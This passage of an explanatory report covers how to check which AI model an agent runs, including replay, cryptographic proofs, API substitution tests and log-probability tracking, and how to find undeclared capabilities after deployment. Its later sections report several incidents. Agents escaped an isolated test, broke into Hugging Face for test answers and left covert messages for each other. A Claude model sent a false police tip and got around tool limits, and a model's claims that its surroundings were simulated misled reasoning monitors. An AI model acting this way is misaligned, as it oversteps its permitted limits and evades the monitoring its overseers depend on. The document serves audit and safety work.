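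A substitute that rarely misbehaves is also hard to catch. Suppose someone trains the accounts agent's model to change bank details only when an invoice contains a secret phrase. Random test invoices would almost never contain that phrase. But the training may also change the model's ordinary answers, which would make the substitute easier to detect. Zhou planted hidden triggers in three small open models, and replay detected at least 90% of the altered versions in every configuration. More careful training might leave fewer traces, and Zhou does not establish how far an attacker could reduce them.

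Replay also requires trustworthy records of the inputs and access to the same version of the model. For a closed model, usually only the provider has that version, so the customer must still trust the provider. If one agent in a chain can't be replayed, that undermines the evidence for every agent after it. For example, replaying the accounts agent can show that it processed a supplier summary faithfully, but not whether the agent that wrote the summary was running its declared model.

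### Cryptographic proof of computation

A provider can also attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. Anyone can then check the proof without rerunning the model or having to trust the provider or a chip maker.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026) still put the usual overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the computation needed to run the model.

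That figure is now out of date. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Depending on the model and the length of the text, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. The proof for this sequence is 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a 400-billion-parameter model, hides its weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token.

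Sable proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary from machine to machine. This version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86% of positions, and its scores on standard benchmarks are close to the original's. It is a different model, though, so a developer who wants to rely on the proofs should test and declare the whole-number version. Sable also doesn't hide the weights. Someone could work out a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits open models.

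A proof covers the model's calculation but not the rest of the agent. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could run the right model but feed it fabricated tool results. If the accounts agent's supplier look-up returned a false bank account number, every proof about the model would still be valid.

| Method | Whom or what the customer trusts | Cost | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
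| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and the published hashes | 3% to 15% less output in Cai and colleagues' test | Hardware on sale, but few hosted models offered it in March 2026 |
| Replay | The input records and whoever reruns the model | A second run for each request checked | Usable now for highly repeatable models |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | 41 to 50 times the computing time in Sable | Research prototypes |

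For an accounts agent, attestation is probably the best of these methods once the supplier offers it. Producing a proof for every invoice would cost more than most businesses would accept, but an auditor could ask for proofs for a few disputed ones.

### Testing for a substituted model from outside

All three methods need the provider's cooperation, or at least access to the model. Many developers rent a model through an API, sending text to the provider's servers and getting text back. They may not deal with the company that made the model.

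Some of these services don't deliver what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

A weaker substitute mainly makes claims of presence unreliable, because the accounts agent may start to misread invoices. The same reseller also sold a model labelled "Gemini 2.0 Flash" whose answers matched those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. That kind of swap makes claims of absence unreliable if testers based them on the older model's failures.

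Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect such swaps. One difficult case was quantisation, which lowers the precision of the weights.

- Text classifiers. Earlier work had trained software to tell different models apart by their style, with about 98% accuracy. Asked to separate a model from its own quantised version, similar classifiers scored around 50%, which is no better than guessing.
- Asking the model. Models often gave their family name but almost never a correct size or precision. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.
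- Comparing distributions of answers. A statistical test had some success with larger models when the provider swapped every answer. When the provider swapped only 20% of them, the test did no better than chance.
- Benchmarks. On a broad knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

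Comparing exact answers didn't work either. With randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never fully matched those from a local copy of the same model in 100 queries. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to customers was reliable against a determined provider, and pointed to hardware attestation as the most robust alternative.

Outside tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for detecting a provider that swaps only some of its answers. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, so the method works only for models with published weights. It has three steps:

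1. Collect about 200 answers and calculate how surprising each one would be if the claimed model had written it.
2. Adjust for settings that shift all the answers together, such as an undisclosed temperature.
3. Count the answers that are still very surprising, and raise an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

When 10% of answers were swapped, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-positive rate was at most 7% for each of 26 apparently honest services, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a 10% swap. The new method largely failed in one of the 16 settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected this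 substitute when 10% of answers were swapped, and detected it only 7% of the time when a quarter were.

### Tracking log probabilities

A customer may care less about which model is running than about whether it has changed since the tests. Some services make this easier to check by returning log probabilities as well as text. Before a model picks each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and a log probability is the logarithm of one of these. Nearly any change to the weights shifts these probabilities a little, so they contain far more information about whether the model has changed than the chosen token does.

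Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They do this repeatedly in two periods and average the log probability of each possible token. If aᵢ is the average for token i in the first period, bᵢ the average in the second, and m the number of tokens seen, the difference between the periods is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

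For example, if one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, S is 0.15. These averages vary even when nothing has changed, so the test shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how well log-probability tracking detects small changes to a model. It uses 58 slightly altered versions of a model, made by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. On five models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, where 1 means perfect separation of changed and unchanged models and 0.5 means guessing. A test based on algebra questions scored 0.878 and a comparison of longer answers scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges for the two best methods overlap, but at GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities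 and $332 with the algebra questions. Comparing longer answers would cost $146.

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of a thousandth of the weights. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. On one small model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

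Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all of these affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of the two said it makes changes regularly.

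An alarm doesn't show what changed. The provider may have installed a new model or just new server software. Even a change to the model may not have added a capability, since a single step of fine-tuning is unlikely to teach an agent anything useful. An alarm is therefore best used as a trigger for repeating the tests behind the declaration. The alarm covers only the model, so the accounts agent could gain a browser or a larger token budget without setting it off.

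Providers can easily block this kind of tracking. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models there, which makes each check more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also keep the old model running just to answer the prompt "x".

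### When a model's name stops identifying a system

Most of these tests are designed to detect cheating by providers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that ordinary maintenance is enough to stop a model's name from reliably identifying the system behind it. Providers update weights, hidden prompts, safety filters and server software on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name. They may also serve different versions in different countries, or try an update on some users first.

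Some researchers call a claim "bound" if a later reader can use the system's name to identify the system that the testers examined. Otherwise the claim is "unbound", even if it was true of that system. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

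OpenAI offered a partial remedy by returning a "system fingerprint" with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names over two months in spring 2026, always using the same prompt, settings and account. Each name had between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which developers choose because they expect them to stay fixed.

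These results don't mean that OpenAI ran 223 models under one name, because different servers may produce different fingerprints with the same weights. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the fingerprint covers. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in 2025 at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked, including a dated version of GPT-4o that had 129 fingerprints the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but most of the variation could well be routine and have little effect on what the model can do. The fingerprint is still useless for checking a declaration, because a change caused by a new model would look the same as a harmless one. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

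Ristea and Mavroudis recommend hardware attestation for high-stakes decisions and repeated outside tests for everyday monitoring. To make those tests harder to evade, they would publish some test prompts and keep others secret, changing the secret ones over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the secret ones change, the provider may have tuned the system to pass the public test.

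The accounts agent's developer could avoid much of this trouble by downloading an open-weight model, recording the hash of its weights and running it on the company's own servers. No supplier could then replace the model without the developer noticing. But customers would still have to trust the developer about which model was running, unless the developer also offered attestation.

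## Finding undeclared capabilities after deployment

An agent can match its certificate exactly and still do something its declaration rules out, if the tests behind the declaration missed that capability. Once people are using the agent, the developer can look for missed capabilities by comparing its activity with the declaration, collecting reports of problems, and repeating the old tests with better methods.

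### Comparing the logs with the declaration

A log is a record that software keeps of its own activity. For the accounts agent, a useful log contains every tool call with its inputs and the tool's reply, the account the agent used, and the versions of the model, scaffold and tools in use. The developer also needs records from outside the agent. The agent's log of a supplier look-up shows a search for a name, but only the network log shows that the search text went to an outside register. The database's log is the best evidence of whether a bank account number changed.

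To check a claim that an agent cannot do something, the developer searches for cases where it did. For "cannot send company data outside", the developer would look for connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list, then check what the agent sent. One confirmed case disproves the claim. Capabilities omitted from the declaration are harder to find because there is no specific claim to test. The developer has to sort the agent's actions by type and look for types missing from the declaration.

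Often no single party sees all the records. The accounts agent's developer may hold the model's transcripts, while the customer holds the database and network logs. Each could review its own records and find nothing unusual.

A failed or blocked attempt in the log shows that the agent was inclined to do something, but not whether it can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents harm, but someone would have to repeat the attempt in a sealed copy of the environment to learn whether it would have worked.

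A long record without incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company puts 1,000 invoices a week through the accounts agent for 50 weeks, and no bank details change. The agent's rate of changing them on invoices like these is then probably below 0.006%, by the bound from the first section. But nearly all of the invoices came from honest suppliers. If one in 10,000 was a skilled attempt at fraud, the log includes about five such attempts, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. The developer's test with 300 malicious invoices is much stronger evidence about fraud than a year of ordinary use.

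### Undeclared capabilities and unauthorised actions

An unauthorised action is one that the agent had no permission to take. It is evidence of an undeclared capability only if the declaration denied or omitted the ability behind it. The accounts agent's log could contain any of these four combinations:

| Logged action | Ability in the declaration | Permission | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
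| Drafts a reply to a supplier | Declared | Allowed | Nothing to report |
| Translates a German invoice for a clerk | Omitted | Allowed | Undeclared capability |
| Drafts an email to a supplier it was told not to contact | Declared | Forbidden | Unauthorised action |
| Changes a supplier's bank account number | Denied | Forbidden | Both |

If someone finds an undeclared capability, the developer has to correct the declaration, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. After an unauthorised action, the declaration may still be accurate, but the developer needs better controls or a better-behaved model.

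AISI's cyber test in July 2026 shows the difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, but that the model still went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. A declaration that listed internet access would have been accurate on that point in every run.

### OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026

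In the OpenAI incident described in the first section, the agents did something that was forbidden and was supposed to be impossible. The design of the test environment was the closest thing to a capability declaration. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work in order to measure their full ability.

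The agents got out through a flaw in that package service and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. OpenAI learned that its models could attack real systems without seeing their source code, and that agents in separate runs could work together. The agents left messages for one another in the package service, at first using only access OpenAI had given them, so a reviewer who looked for broken controls would have missed this capability.

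OpenAI's later technical report makes it possible to work out how long detection took:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By 26 May | Agents in training runs get around the controls and reach the internet; an internal team sees some disallowed access at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the cyber evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
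| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with new protections |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity that began on 8 July. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since agents first got out. Agents triggered the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice without that attack, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

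By 5 July, OpenAI had enough evidence to withdraw any claim that the package service could contain these agents. It fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests, but the agents escaped through a different flaw the next day. Fixing one flaw doesn't remove an agent's ability to find another. Leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the messages between agents were, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

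### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious cases. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's page-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

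In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when, on 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions are again the closest thing to a declaration. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

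Anyone who gives an agent a browser for this kind of work should expect that it can submit a form, so the false tip showed a gap in the instructions and something about Claude's judgement, but hardly a new capability. The cases where Claude got around a limit on its page-fetching tool are closer to an undeclared capability, because a declaration that relied on that limit would have been false. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

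Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Searching old transcripts

A developer can also search old logs for capabilities that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

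Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In all four, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything. The statement was wrong in the same way as a declaration that the accounts agent has read-only access when its database account accepts changes. A simple connection test before each run could have caught the mistake.

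Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. Software that compares logs with a declaration should therefore check the agent's actions first. For example, a rule that flags every connection to an unlisted address works regardless of the model's reasoning about that address.

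### Incident reports

Incident reports can come from the developer, a customer or anyone the agent harmed. A report is most useful for checking a declaration if it gives the agent's version, tools, permissions and instructions, what the agent did, and when people noticed. Any reported effect that the declaration denies or leaves out is a mismatch.

People affected by an agent often can't write such a report. Hugging Face realised that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records, marked as spam, and didn't know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them. Developers have the missing details but can't publish all of them. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in its October cases and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names and some details from its public report,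 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore can't tell exactly which controls Claude got past.

### Repeating tests on an agent in service

Repeating tests can reveal a capability before it harms anyone. The tester records the same information as in the original test, plus the date and any changes to the elicitation. If the agent succeeds at a task that the declaration rules out, that is a mismatch. The developer normally sees it first, and customers find out only if the developer revises the declaration.

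If an agent passes a test that it failed before, the agent may have changed or the testers may have improved. If the accounts agent's developer has kept a copy of the original version, running the new test on both versions will usually show which. If both pass, the original declaration was wrong, and if only the current version passes, an update probably added the capability.

Incidents are a good source of new tests. Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this serious in its pre-release checks, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure the models' inclinations, so the lower rate doesn't mean the newer models are less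 able to do harm.

Outside assessments need repeating too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. About ten weeks later, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most of the evidence in this section comes from companies' private logs, and the companies chose what to search for and publish. Since October, two of them have let outside evaluators see more.

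Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

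OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts it. They will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms: OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
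- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will have the run's transcripts and monitoring records.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.
- Transluce has six weeks to review selected internal tests of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), with access to a handful of models and many past transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

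Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

There is a good case for giving external evaluators access during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which is close to auditing a declaration. One claim Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during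 internal use. Evaluators can check this claim against logs, but it covers what models have tried to do, not everything they could do.

The limits on publication may matter most for the capabilities that outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. An internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar capability in another internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but not the public.
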